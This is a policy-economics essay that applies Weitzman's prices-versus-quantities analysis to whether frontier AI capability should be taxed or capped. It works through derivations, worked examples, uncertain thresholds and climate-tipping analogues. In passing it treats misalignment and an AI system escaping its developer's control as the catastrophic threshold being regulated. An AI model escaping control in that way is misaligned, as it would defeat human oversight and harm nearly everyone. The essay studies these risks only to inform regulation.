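# The steepness of marginal damage near dangerous AI capability thresholds

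## Taxes, caps and the comparison of slopes

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. Frontier capability is what the best of these systems can do, treated as a quantity that rises over time and that policy can restrain. Some of the harm these systems might cause would fall on people who neither built them nor paid to use them, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a criminal planned with a model's help, or nearly everybody if a developer completely lost control of a system. Companies that don't bear this harm have little financial reason to take it into account, so if left to themselves they will tend to build more capability than is best for society as a whole.

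Economists have studied this problem mainly for pollution, where governments use two instruments, taxes and caps. A tax is a fixed charge per unit of the regulated quantity, and producers choose how much to produce. A cap is a fixed limit on the quantity, whatever it costs to comply. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that when the regulator lacks information, the better instrument depends on how fast the damage from one more unit grows compared with how fast the value of one more unit shrinks. The regulator should use a cap if the damage grows faster and a tax if the value shrinks faster. The choice for frontier AI therefore depends on whether expected harm jumps near some level of capability or builds up gradually, which is still disputed.

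### Charging for capability or limiting it

Both taxes and caps have advocates in AI policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation that would include pacing the frontier and speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. He rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* comes closer to a strict cap. It calls for evolving limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people, and proposes measuring this with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), which dates the proposal to 30 November, explains perplexity as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

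Proposals to tax AI have mostly been motivated by economic risks rather than dangerous capabilities. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* describes a "compute tax" on the computing power behind AI, whose supporters hope to offset job losses, slow automation and raise revenue. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, opposes the tax but quotes the economist Anton Korinek on how quickly it has entered the mainstream. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want a "token tax", a surcharge on each use of a model, also to address economic risks. The tax that competes with a cap is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which makes producers pay for the harm their activity does to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes it from taxes that raise public revenue, and none of the proposals above is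 quite a tax of this kind. If the regulator sets a Pigouvian tax below the true external cost, producers don't pay for part of the harm.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack post by felipecalerof, argues on grounds close to Weitzman's that sharp discontinuities in harm favour caps and smoothly growing harm favours taxes. It proposes a hard cap on the computing power that a company may devote to research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap.

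Testing an argument of that kind requires exact definitions of its quantities. External damage is harm from AI that falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Most of this harm has not happened and may never happen, so the useful quantity is expected damage, the sum of possible external damages, each weighted by its probability. Marginal damage is the extra expected damage from one more unit of frontier capability. The marginal value of capability is the benefit from one more unit, which society loses if it forgoes that unit.

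The choice of unit is partly discretionary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) uses an index that runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Perplexity and computing power would give other scales. Doubling or halving the unit doesn't affect Weitzman's comparison, because both slopes change in the same proportion, but a nonlinear change of scale does. For example, a charge per unit of computing power and a charge per doubling are different taxes that developers respond to differently, and damage that looks steep on one scale can look flat on the other. The comparison therefore always concerns a particular regulated quantity.

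### A large harm need not be a steep one

The height of marginal damage is how much expected damage the next unit of capability adds. Its slope, or steepness, is how fast that amount grows as capability rises. People who fear a catastrophe usually have the height in mind, but draw a conclusion that only the slope would support.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 monetary units of harm, and each extra unit of capability adds one percentage point to its probability. Marginal damage is then 10 at every level of capability. That may well justify a heavy tax, or giving up a great deal of capability, but the slope of marginal damage is zero. If the probability instead stays at 1 percent up to some level and reaches 30 percent one unit later, marginal damage is zero up to that level and 290 for the next unit, a very steep rise. The catastrophe is all-or-nothing in both cases, so the difference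 in steepness comes from how its probability changes with capability.

felipecalerof argues that hard caps "may be a better fit" for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) and other catastrophic risks because AI either causes a catastrophe or does not. But even if the outcome is all-or-nothing, expected damage rises steeply with capability only if the probability of catastrophe does too, and that requires separate evidence.

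The size of the harm still affects the slope of marginal damage. Expected damage is harm multiplied by probability, so a larger harm magnifies any curvature in the probability. Suppose each unit of capability raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points more than the previous unit did. The slope of marginal damage is then 1 if the harm is 1,000, and 100 if the harm is 100,000. If the harm is enormous, even a mild acceleration in the probability produces a steep curve, but some acceleration is still necessary.

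Carbon dioxide is the standard example of a serious harm with nearly flat marginal damage. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, summarises the literature's argument that the damage comes from the stock of gas in the atmosphere, and that emissions over a regulatory period of five or ten years are a tiny fraction of that stock. Each further tonne within the period therefore does nearly the same damage as the last, and economists who accept this reasoning strongly favour a tax over tradeable permits. The reasoning applies to AI only if the regulated activity cannot move the dangerous quantity far before the regulator can act again. In the scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, progress at full speed from automated software engineering to systems that dominate top experts takes a year and a half, well within a five-year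 regulatory period. Damage could still be flat over that range, but the stock-and-flow argument gives no reason to expect it.

### Where a tax and a cap come apart

Call frontier capability q and write the two curves as straight lines:

marginal value = a − bq

marginal damage = c + dq

Marginal value falls at rate b and marginal damage rises at rate d, where b and d are both positive. Marginal value is net of what developers spend on chips, electricity and staff. We assume for simplicity that developers can charge customers what the capability is worth to them. With no policy, developers would then increase capability until marginal value reached zero, at q = a/b.

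Society does best where the two lines cross, at

q* = (a − c)/(b + d).

A regulator who knows all four numbers can either forbid capability beyond q* or set a tax equal to marginal damage at q*, which is also marginal value at q*. Under the tax, developers will stop at q* because the next unit would earn less than the tax. Weitzman describes a "formal identity" between the two instruments under perfect certainty, provided the curves have the usual convex shape. If marginal value rose with capability instead of falling, no fixed tax rate would hold developers at an intermediate level, since any rate low enough to let them start would also let them continue.

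The identity ends when the regulator does not know what capability is worth to developers. Companies see their own order books and their own research, and regulators see them late or not at all. Weitzman thought of this less as genuine randomness than as an information gap. Write it as an extra term in marginal value:

marginal value = a − bq + e

where e averages zero and has variance s². Developers know e when they decide. The regulator has to fix its instrument beforehand, knowing only how large e tends to be.

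A cap fixes capability and lets the value of the last unit vary, while a tax keeps the value of the last unit equal to the tax and lets capability vary. Gan finds the same pattern in rules for pacing AI development. A rule that fixes how a company divides its computing power also fixes when capabilities arrive, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling on monthly risk controls the danger and lets the length of the delay vary.

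### Deriving the rule

If the regulator could see e, it would choose the level at which the new value line crosses the damage line:

ideal level = q* + e/(b + d).

When capability turns out to be worth more than expected, society should have somewhat more of it. How much more depends on how quickly damage increases.

Because the regulator expects e to be zero, the best cap is q*. Capability under this cap does not respond to e, so it misses the ideal by e/(b + d).

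The best tax is the one that would produce q* on average, which is a − bq*. Developers expand until a − bq + e equals the tax, and that happens at

level under the tax = q* + e/b.

Developers respond in the right direction but too strongly, because they account for falling value but not for rising damage. The overshoot is e/b − e/(b + d) = de/(b(b + d)).

The cost of a miss follows from the geometry. Marginal value and marginal damage are equal at the ideal level. Move x units away and a gap of (b + d)x opens between them, so the welfare lost is the area of a triangle with base x and that height, or (b + d)x²/2. Put the two misses into this expression, average over e, and the expected losses are

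loss under the cap = s²/(2(b + d))

loss under the tax = s²d²/(2b²(b + d)).

The advantage of the tax is the loss it avoids, the cap's loss minus its own:

s²/(2(b + d)) × (1 − d²/b²) = s²(b − d)/(2b²).

The last step uses b² − d² = (b − d)(b + d), and the factor (b + d) cancels. Since s² and b² are positive, the sign depends only on b − d. A tax is better if marginal value falls faster than marginal damage rises, and a cap is better if marginal damage is steeper. The constants a and c, which set the heights of the lines, do not appear in the result.

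Weitzman's own version, equation 20 of his paper, looks different because he treats the regulated quantity as a good thing, clean air in place of pollution. In AI terms his good is capability forgone. His benefit B is then the damage avoided by forgoing it, and his cost C is the value given up, which is nearly the reverse of how people talk about the benefits and costs of AI. He obtains

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

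where Δ is the advantage of prices over quantities, σ² is the variance of marginal cost, and B″ and C″ are the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal cost. Each further unit of capability forgone avoids less damage than the one before, so B″ = −d. Each further unit forgone costs more than the one before, so C″ = b. Substituting these, with σ² = s², gives −s²d/(2b²) + s²/(2b), which is the expression above.

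His positive term, s²/(2b), is the value gained when developers build more in the circumstances where capability is worth more. The negative term, s²d/(2b²), is the added harm from letting capability fluctuate. When marginal damage slopes upward, the extra harm in years of high capability exceeds the harm avoided in years of low capability.

### A worked example

Let a = 24, b = 2 and s² = 4, with e equally likely to be +2 or −2. Suppose there are two possible marginal damage curves, a gentle one at 19 + 0.5q and a steep one at 4 + 8q. Both cross the expected value line at q* = 2, where marginal damage is 20, so the regulator would choose the same cap, 2, and the same tax, 20, with either curve.

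Under the tax, developers go to 3 when e is +2 and to 1 when e is −2. On the gentle curve, moving from 2 to 3 in the good case creates value of 21 and adds damage of 20.25, so the tax does better than the cap by 0.75. Moving from 2 to 1 in the bad case gives up value of 19 and avoids damage of 19.75, so the tax is again better by 0.75.

On the steep curve, adding the unit of capability between 2 and 3 still gains 21, and forgoing the unit between 1 and 2 still gives up 19. But the added unit now does damage of 24, and forgoing the other avoids only 16, so the tax does worse than the cap by 3 in both cases. At a capability of 3, marginal damage is 28, while developers still pay a tax of 20.

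| Steepness of marginal damage (d) | Expected loss under the cap | Expected loss under the tax | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 3.20 | −3.00 |

As marginal damage steepens, the loss from a cap shrinks because the ideal level hardly moves and a fixed limit stays close to it. The loss from a tax rises from zero to sixteen times the loss from the cap.

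### Near-kinked benefits and disastrous prices

The asymmetry in that table is general, as Weitzman noticed. With b and s² given, the advantage of a tax can never exceed s²/(2b), which is 1 in the example, while the advantage of a cap grows without limit as d rises. He concludes that a price is the wrong tool when benefits are "almost kinked" at the best level of output, so that the planner must avoid even small errors. His examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence, and the level of offence that just overcomes a given defence. He also mentions emergencies and natural calamities, and in a footnote describes a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, since their costs would differ widely, but it would be better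 than setting a price per flight and finding out afterwards how many flights were supplied.

He concludes from these limiting cases that prices can be a "disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". A tax does catastrophically badly if marginal damage is very steep. It also does so if marginal value is nearly flat, because a small error in setting the charge then changes the quantity by a very large amount. A tax does enormously well only in what he calls a "thin set of circumstances", where both slopes are close to zero and the value slope is still the larger. A planner unsure of both slopes will therefore lean towards quantities to avoid very bad mistakes.

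Anyone worried about AI could easily read too much into this remark. It compares the formula's behavior at its extremes and doesn't count real cases, and Weitzman hedges it with "in some sense it looks as if". He also names many situations in which prices have a solid advantage. The remark does show that wrongly choosing a tax on a steep curve can do far more harm than wrongly choosing a cap on a flat one. The infinities come from the straight-line approximation, which breaks down across a real jump.

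Weitzman supports the conservative lesson with a second calculation. Suppose the regulator is unsure both where developers' value line lies and how strongly they respond to a given tax. Let v be the variance of that response when its average is set to 1. The damage term is then multiplied by 1 + v, while the flexibility term does not change. With v = 1, the tax's advantage on the gentle curve falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the cap's advantage on the steep curve grows from 3 to 7. This is probably the part of his argument for quantities that transfers best to AI, because no government has ever taxed frontier capability and the response to such a tax is very hard to predict.

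### How far the rule travels

The derivation treats developers as a single producer. With several, a tax has a further advantage because those who value capability most expand while the others hold back, and some of their cost surprises cancel out. For n producers of equal size, Weitzman's formula amounts to multiplying the damage term by r + (1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between their marginal costs. On the steep curve, four developers with uncorrelated costs would reduce the cap's lead from 3 to zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the lead would still be 2.7. For companies that use similar chips and methods and sell to similar customers, the lead is likely to be closer to 2.7.

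A deeper difficulty is that the result for many producers assumes harm depends on total output, as with tonnes of sulphur dioxide, whereas frontier capability depends on the most capable developer. If one developer finds it unexpectedly profitable to go further, the frontier advances even if three others hold back. The same difficulty affects permit trading. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) offers the European Union's carbon market as a model, with covered emissions down by roughly 47 percent since 2005. Trading works there because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. felipecalerof points out that computing power is different, because a unit spent on frontier research does not carry the same risks as a unit spent in a start-up.

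Instead of a single tax or a single cap, the regulator could charge each level of capability its own marginal damage, 20 at a level of 2 and 28 at a level of 3 on the steep curve. A developer facing that schedule would pick the ideal level whatever e turned out to be. Weitzman conceded that there was no good theoretical reason to consider only single prices and single quantities. He did so because they are simple, familiar and commonly contrasted, and because complicated instructions are hard to draw up and understand. In his 2018 paper, Weitzman adds that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity must do at least as well as either instrument alone, which he credits to Roberts and Spence in 1976. The mixture of a cap with a progressive tax beneath it belongs to the same family. But setting a schedule of charges that matches marginal damage requires detailed knowledge of the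 damage curve, which is especially scarce for AI.

Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, argues that Weitzman's regulator has a lot of information and few instruments, while real regulators often have little information and could use many instruments. Kang's regulator may choose any pricing schedule. It knows the average harm or benefit per unit but not which users are responsible for it, and it judges each policy by its worst case. The best policy is then a quantity control, with a ceiling for harmful activities and a floor for beneficial ones. This result weakens if the regulator knows something about who does the harm. In Kang's leading example, vaccination, a uniform subsidy becomes optimal if the people keenest to be vaccinated also confer the largest benefit on others. For a harmful activity, the same logic favours a tax if the keenest users are the less harmful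 ones. For frontier AI the opposite seems at least as likely, and felipecalerof concedes in a footnote that the companies willing to pay most for research computing may be the ones closest to a dangerous feedback loop.

Measurement costs can settle the choice between a tax and a cap before anyone compares slopes. Weitzman observed that a price starts at a great disadvantage when output is expensive to monitor on a continuous scale but cheap to test against a given level, as with pollutants seeping from open-pit mines. Many tests of dangerous capability are also pass-or-fail, which suits a limit but provides no quantity to tax. Computing power and perplexity are continuous, so a tax on either would be feasible in that respect, but it would fall on a proxy for capability.

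*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the model to several jurisdictions that affect one another and interact strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still compare the slope of its own marginal benefit with the slope of its own marginal cost. A country that hosted all the AI developers but suffered only an eighth of the harm would face a damage slope of 1 if the world's were 8. With b = 2, it would be right to choose a tax in its own interest, while a regulator acting for everyone would choose a cap.

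Finally, the comparison matters only for as long as the regulator cannot change its decision. Weitzman noted that if planners could adjust continuously and producers responded at once, the choice of instrument would depend on other considerations. OpenAI's limits are meant to evolve, and felipecalerof wants taxes and caps that regulators can adjust as evidence arrives. Frequent revision reduces s², the uncertainty that remains while an instrument is in force, and so reduces the loss from choosing the wrong instrument. The size of that reduction depends on whether officials can revise the instrument faster than the value of capability changes.

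### Why uncertainty about damage drops out

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows the damage curve exactly. This is unrealistic for AI, but relaxing the assumption does not change the rule. If marginal damage is instead c + dq + u, where u averages zero and is independent of e, developers do not respond to u, because the damage falls on others. Capability is therefore q* under a cap and q* + e/b under a tax, whatever the value of u. The extra damage that u causes under the tax, compared with the cap, is u multiplied by e/b, which averages zero because u and e are independent.

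Uncertainty about damage hurts the tax and the cap equally. If w is the variance of u, each loses a further w/(2(b + d)) compared with what a regulator who knew the damage in advance could achieve, and this term cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The uncertainty is therefore no reason to prefer either instrument, but it is a reason to study the damage and to adopt rules that respond to the findings. Examples of such rules are OpenAI's second principle, that progress past a capability threshold should wait until developers have demonstrated sufficient safeguards, and Gan's ceiling on assessed risk.

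The cancellation fails if value and damage are correlated. In a footnote Weitzman gives the corrected formula, which in AI terms subtracts k/b from the advantage of the tax, where k is the covariance of e and u. If capability tends to be unexpectedly valuable in the same circumstances in which it is unexpectedly dangerous, a tax permits the most expansion when expansion does the most harm. On the gentle curve, a covariance of 1.5 is enough to erase the tax's lead of 0.75. If u varies as much as e does, that is a correlation of only 0.375. A positive correlation is plausible for skills that are valuable to both defenders and attackers, such as finding flaws in software. A negative correlation would strengthen the case for a tax, and could arise if the most profitable systems were also the easiest to control.

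The term u also raises or lowers the whole damage line without changing its slope. If uncertainty about the slope is unrelated to the uncertainties about value, only the average slope enters Weitzman's generalised formula. The d in the rule is therefore the slope of expected damage, averaged over everything the regulator considers possible, including the different capability levels at which a jump might occur.

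## How not knowing the threshold changes expected damage

Suppose frontier capability causes no damage until it passes some level T, and then causes a single loss L. T might be the level at which a system could escape its developer's control. If the regulator knows T, expected damage is a step from zero to L at T. Marginal damage is zero on both sides of the step, because the whole loss comes from the small increment that crosses T. This is the most extreme version of Weitzman's kinked case, and the obvious policy is a cap just below T.

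In practice nobody knows T. Let F(q) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below q, and let f(q) be the density, meaning the probability per unit of capability that the threshold lies just at q. Then

expected damage = L F(q)

marginal damage = L f(q)

slope of marginal damage = L f′(q).

Expected damage is the loss multiplied by the chance that q is already past the threshold. Marginal damage is the loss multiplied by f, the chance per unit that the next small step crosses it. The slope of marginal damage depends on f′, which is positive if the next step is more likely to cross the threshold than the last one was. Damage still jumps at the threshold in every possible state of the world, but expected damage rises gradually because the threshold is in a different place in each state.

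### How steep the ramp is

Suppose beliefs about T follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation τ. Its density changes at the rate

f′(q) = f(q)(m − q)/τ².

This is largest at q = m − τ, one standard deviation below the mean, where the slope of marginal damage is

L e^(−1/2)/(τ²√(2π)) ≈ 0.242 L/τ².

Tripling the uncertainty about the threshold cuts the peak slope of marginal damage ninefold. Peak marginal damage, which is about 0.399 L/τ and occurs at the mean, falls only threefold. These ratios hold for a distribution of any shape. If we stretch the curve sideways by a factor of three, its height must fall to a third to keep the total probability at one, and the curve climbs to that lower height over three times the distance.

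With L = 1,000, the figures for a narrow and a wide spread of beliefs are:

| Capability | Chance that the threshold lies below | Marginal damage, τ = 5 | Slope, τ = 5 | Marginal damage, τ = 15 | Slope, τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m − 2τ | 2% | 10.8 | +4.3 | 3.6 | +0.5 |
| m − τ | 16% | 48.4 | +9.7 | 16.1 | +1.1 |
| m | 50% | 79.8 | 0 | 26.6 | 0 |
| m + τ | 84% | 48.4 | −9.7 | 16.1 | −1.1 |
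| m + 2τ | 98% | 10.8 | −4.3 | 3.6 | −0.5 |

If marginal value falls at a rate of 2 per unit, as in the earlier worked example, the marginal damage curve is much steeper than the marginal value curve over some range when the spread is narrow, but not over any range when the spread is wide.

Uncertainty also raises expected damage at capability levels below the mean threshold. If the mean is 50 and capability is 40, increasing τ from 5 to 15 raises the chance of having passed the threshold from 2 to 25 percent, and expected damage from 23 to 252. A regulator who becomes less sure where the threshold lies should therefore expect damage to rise more gradually with capability, and should worry more about lower capability levels.

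Beyond the mean, the slope of expected marginal damage turns negative, because the frontier is more likely than not already past the threshold and each further unit adds less expected damage. Weitzman's formula still applies if the slope is mildly negative, and it favours the tax even more. But if marginal damage falls faster than marginal value, the point where the two curves cross is worse than the points around it, so the regulator does better to stop well short of it or go well beyond it. This could easily happen with the narrow spread, where the slope reaches −9.7.

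If the threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and L is still 1,000, marginal damage is a constant 10 throughout that range, as in the earlier example of a catastrophe that grows steadily more likely. A tax of 10 is then the better instrument, no matter how slowly marginal value falls. Marginal damage changes only at the ends of the range, jumping from zero to 10 at the bottom and dropping back to zero at the top. This is roughly the belief of someone who can name a range for the threshold but has no view about where in that range it lies.

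### What safe passage rules out

So far the regulator has made one decision and learned nothing along the way. But if crossing the threshold does visible harm at once, reaching a level without harm proves that the threshold is not below it. The remaining probability has to add up to one again, so the regulator divides the density by the probability that the threshold is still ahead. The result is the hazard rate,

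h(q) = f(q)/(1 − F(q)),

the chance per unit of crossing the threshold now, given that nobody has crossed it yet.

If the threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, the first unit carries a 1 percent risk of crossing it. After reaching 50 safely, the next unit carries a 2 percent risk, and after reaching 90 safely, it carries a 10 percent risk. With L = 1,000, the marginal damage of going further at these three points is 10, 20 and 100. Marginal damage was constant in the original plan, but it rises along the way because each safe step leaves the same total probability spread over a smaller range.

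Under the normal distribution, learning also keeps marginal damage from declining beyond the mean. With τ = 5, marginal damage under the original plan is 80 at the mean and 48 one standard deviation above it. For a regulator who has reached those levels safely, the figures are 160 and 305.

In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) worked out how this kind of learning changes the best policy. They added a temperature threshold to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. Crossing the threshold permanently changes the climate system, in one version by making temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide and in another by weakening the ability of oceans and soils to absorb the gas. The policymaker considers the threshold equally likely to lie at any temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper bound,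 which is 4.27°C in the base case. A further 0.1°C of warming therefore carries about a 3 percent risk of crossing the threshold when warming is at 1°C, and about an 8 percent risk at 3°C.

The possibility of tipping raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 a tonne of carbon dioxide to $13.50 or $14 in the most severe versions. Most of the increase came from what Lemoine and Traeger call the marginal hazard effect, the added probability of crossing the threshold multiplied by the welfare lost if that happens. The tax also reflects that emissions may do a different amount of harm after the threshold than before it, but this mattered little because the annual risk of crossing it was small. A later version of the work, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), found that the possibility of tipping raises the tax more strongly over time and lowers the best peak temperature by up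 to 0.5°C.

These effects weakened as the range of possible thresholds widened. The 2015 tax rose as high as $16.50 with an upper bound of 3°C, but fell back towards its level without tipping as the bound increased to 9°C. The range in Lemoine and Traeger's model widens only upward, which also raises the average threshold. In the earlier example, a wider spread made a capability of 40 more dangerous because beliefs widened in both directions around a fixed mean, which put more probability on low thresholds.

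Learning also produces a new kink in expected damage at the highest level reached so far. Below that level, the chance of crossing the threshold is zero. Just above it, the hazard rate applies, so marginal damage jumps there whatever the original distribution looked like. In a variant of the climate model where temperature responds to emissions immediately, the best policy keeps temperature at the highest level known to be safe for most of a century, because emitting another unit isn't worth the risk and emitting one less would gain no safety.

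In the full model, temperature keeps rising for years after emissions, and this plateau disappears. By the time temperature peaks, the carbon dioxide concentration is already falling, and holding temperature steady would usually require emissions to increase again. Inertia also reduces the effect of this year's emissions on this year's risk, so the jump in marginal damage is smaller.

For AI, a kink in expected damage at the current frontier supports holding capability where it is when the value of the next unit is clearly below the expected harm. It is a weaker argument for a cap than it seems, because a charge can apply only to capability beyond the frontier. Taxing all capability at the new, higher rate could wastefully push developers back from levels already shown to be safe, but the narrower charge avoids this. If beliefs about the threshold are uniform over a range above the frontier,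 the narrower charge equals expected marginal damage at every level in that range.

### Thresholds that teach less

How much a safe record should reassure a regulator depends on whether the threshold is fixed but unknown or moves at random, a distinction Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) draw in *The Economics of Tipping Points*. With a fixed threshold, a level that was safe yesterday is safe today. Tsur and Zemel showed in 1996 that regulators in this case should stay put from any starting point within a certain interval, because advancing risks too much and retreating makes them no safer. With a random threshold, no level is completely safe, and retreating does reduce the danger. A capability that is harmless in normal times might be disastrous during a war or a financial panic, so the assumption of a fixed threshold could easily be wrong for AI.

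Getting through periods without a catastrophe can also lower the perceived risk of continuing. In a model by Gerlagh and Liski that Li and colleagues describe, the policymaker doesn't know whether the chance of a catastrophe is λ in every period or zero. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at first and λ is 10 percent. The perceived risk in the first period is then 5 percent. After ten periods without a catastrophe, the probability that the danger is real has fallen to about 26 percent, and the perceived risk in the next period is about 2.6 percent.

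In Lemoine and Traeger's model, by contrast, a safe record increases the risk of the next step, because the policymaker believes the threshold lies below an upper bound and each safe step leaves fewer places where it could be. In practice both effects may be present. People who disagree about whether each safe release of a more capable AI system is good or bad news about the next one may only disagree about how likely it is that there is no threshold.

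The probabilities are guesses, and some people prefer betting on well-measured odds to betting on guesses. Lemoine and Traeger let their policymaker be averse to this ambiguity. Even extreme aversion raised the 2015 carbon tax by only 6 percent for their medium-strength tipping points, much less than the tipping points themselves did.

### Harm that arrives late

All of this assumes that a crossing is immediately apparent. If harm follows after a delay, the absence of harm so far is much weaker evidence that no one has crossed the threshold. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2020) separates the moment someone triggers a catastrophe from the moment it occurs. In its model, a triggered catastrophe has a constant chance of occurring in each period, so a crossing can stay hidden for a while. The paper uses the example of a skater on thinning ice, who can still turn back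 after the first crack and whose danger when the ice breaks depends on the distance to the shore.

When damage appears only some time after the threshold is crossed, a safe record is weaker evidence of safety the faster capabilities advance. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the delay averages two years, and the frontier has climbed from 0 to 20 without any damage. If the climb took ten years at a steady pace, the probability that the threshold has already been crossed is about 5 percent. If it took one year, the probability is about 16 percent, not much below the 20 percent that a regulator with no observations would assign. Frontier AI is probably closer to the fast case. In the scenario that Gan borrowed, full-speed progress lasts a year and a half, and a delay of several months would hide a crossing for much of that time.

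The possibility that a catastrophe is already under way changes the cost of going further. In Liski and Salanié's model the expected cost of one more unit is

[α/(α + δ)] × [πL′ + (1 − π)hL].

Here π is the probability that someone has already triggered the catastrophe, L′ is the increase in the loss per unit of capability, 1/α is the average delay and δ is the discount rate. With probability 1 − π the threshold has not yet been crossed, and the expected damage from another unit is the hazard multiplied by the loss. If it has been crossed, which has probability π, another unit only makes the eventual loss larger. The factor in front discounts for the delay. At a 5 percent discount rate, that factor is 0.91 for an average delay of two years and 0.29 for one of fifty.

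If the loss is the same at every level of capability, L′ is zero, and a larger π lowers the expected damage from going further. A planner who suspects that the disaster is already coming should then take the remaining benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalistic behaviour. If the loss grows quickly with capability, the planner should retreat, then advance again after a quiet period long enough to show that the threshold probably wasn't crossed. The harm from losing control of an AI system would presumably depend on how capable the system was and how widely people had deployed it, which favours retreat unless the whole loss is already certain, in which case capping capability would not reduce it.

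### Pizer's test on climate catastrophe

In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) calculated how far a catastrophic threshold should shift the choice of climate policy from taxes to caps, twenty years before anyone asked the same question about AI. He used a modified DICE model with more than a thousand possible states of the world, 13 uncertain parameters and random permanent shocks to growth. He searched for the best carbon tax and the best limit on emissions with tradable permits, with both policies set in advance for fifty years and never revised. The model assumes that emissions drop to a low level at no cost from 2060, which keeps events in the distant future from dominating the comparison.

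Damage in the model is a share of world output that depends on warming divided by three degrees, raised to a power. That exponent controls steepness. At three degrees the loss is about 1.3 percent of output whatever the exponent. At six degrees it is about 5 percent with an exponent of 2, 45 percent with an exponent of 6 and, by the same formula, about 98 percent with an exponent of 12. Pizer varied the exponent from 2, the usual quadratic assumption, to 12, his catastrophic case. The results at the two ends were:

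| | Quadratic damages (exponent 2) | Catastrophic damages (exponent 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the best tax | $138 billion | over $34 trillion |
| Expected gain from the best emissions limit | $20 billion | over $34 trillion |
| Better instrument, and its lead | Tax, by $118 billion | Limit, by over $600 billion |
| Best tax per tonne of carbon, 2010 to 2060 | $8 rising to $30 | $35 rising to over $500 |
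| Best limit in billion tonnes of carbon, 2010 to 2060 | 13 rising to nearly 34 | 10 falling to under 8 |

In Pizer's model, the preference switches from taxes to caps when the damage exponent reaches about 6. At that exponent, six degrees of warming would destroy nearly half of world output, so even a rather catastrophic damage curve was not steep enough to favour the cap. Between exponents of 2 and 3, the dollar advantage of the tax grows as damage gets steeper, which Weitzman's formula with fixed slopes would not predict. In Pizer's model, the best amount of abatement also changes with the damage curve. If damage is nearly flat, the best policy cuts emissions very little, so the choice of instrument hardly matters.

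The cap's $600 billion advantage is less than 2 percent of the gain from either policy, and Pizer found that this share never exceeded 10 percent. In the quadratic case, the tax's gain was almost seven times the cap's. The first of his two reasons for the difference is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that any policy that avoids it captures nearly all of the available gain. A tax has to be high enough to keep emissions down even when cutting them turns out to be expensive, so in most other cases it cuts them more than necessary. The excess cuts cost little compared with the catastrophe.

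The other reason is that a limit on emissions doesn't directly control temperature. In the model, the share of emitted carbon that stays in the atmosphere could be from 50 to 78 percent, and a doubling of carbon dioxide could eventually warm the planet by 1.46 to 4.39 degrees. As with the tax, a regulator who wants to be sure of staying below three degrees must set the limit for the worst combination, and will cut emissions too much in most of the others.

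This second reason probably applies with more force to AI. A limit on computing power restrains a precursor of capability, which is in turn a precursor of harm. Uncertainty about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce therefore adds to the uncertainty about the threshold. If the two errors are independent and normal, their variances add. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 5, measured in units of capability. The combined standard deviation is about 7, and the peak slope of marginal damage with respect to computing power is half what it would be if the regulator could control capability directly. Better measurement of capability therefore increases the advantage of a cap and makes the cap easier to enforce.

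### The smeared kink

In the simulations, the steep part of the damage curve always begins at three degrees. Pizer made its position uncertain only as an illustration, shifting the curve with an exponent of 6 by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three degrees. The kink could then lie almost anywhere between minus three and plus nine degrees, so the world might already be past it or might not reach it for a century. Averaging over these positions "smeared" the kink into a curve that looked quadratic. He compared it with a quadratic curve that reaches the same loss at six degrees but already shows a loss of about 20 percent of output at three, against 1.3 percent for a curve with a known kink.

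From this he concluded that taxes are the better policy if the threshold is unknown. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the algebra for the normal distribution, but he did not run the smeared curve through the model. The figures of $138 billion and $20 billion come from a quadratic curve with about one-fifteenth of the damage at three degrees, so they don't show whether taxes would have an advantage on a curve that is both smeared and severe, or how large it would be.

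Li and colleagues write that where a system can tip, price policies may fail to steer it efficiently and quantity regulations could be more appropriate. They are discussing models where the planner knows the threshold's position, so this doesn't conflict with Pizer's view of unknown thresholds.

### What a chosen policy reveals

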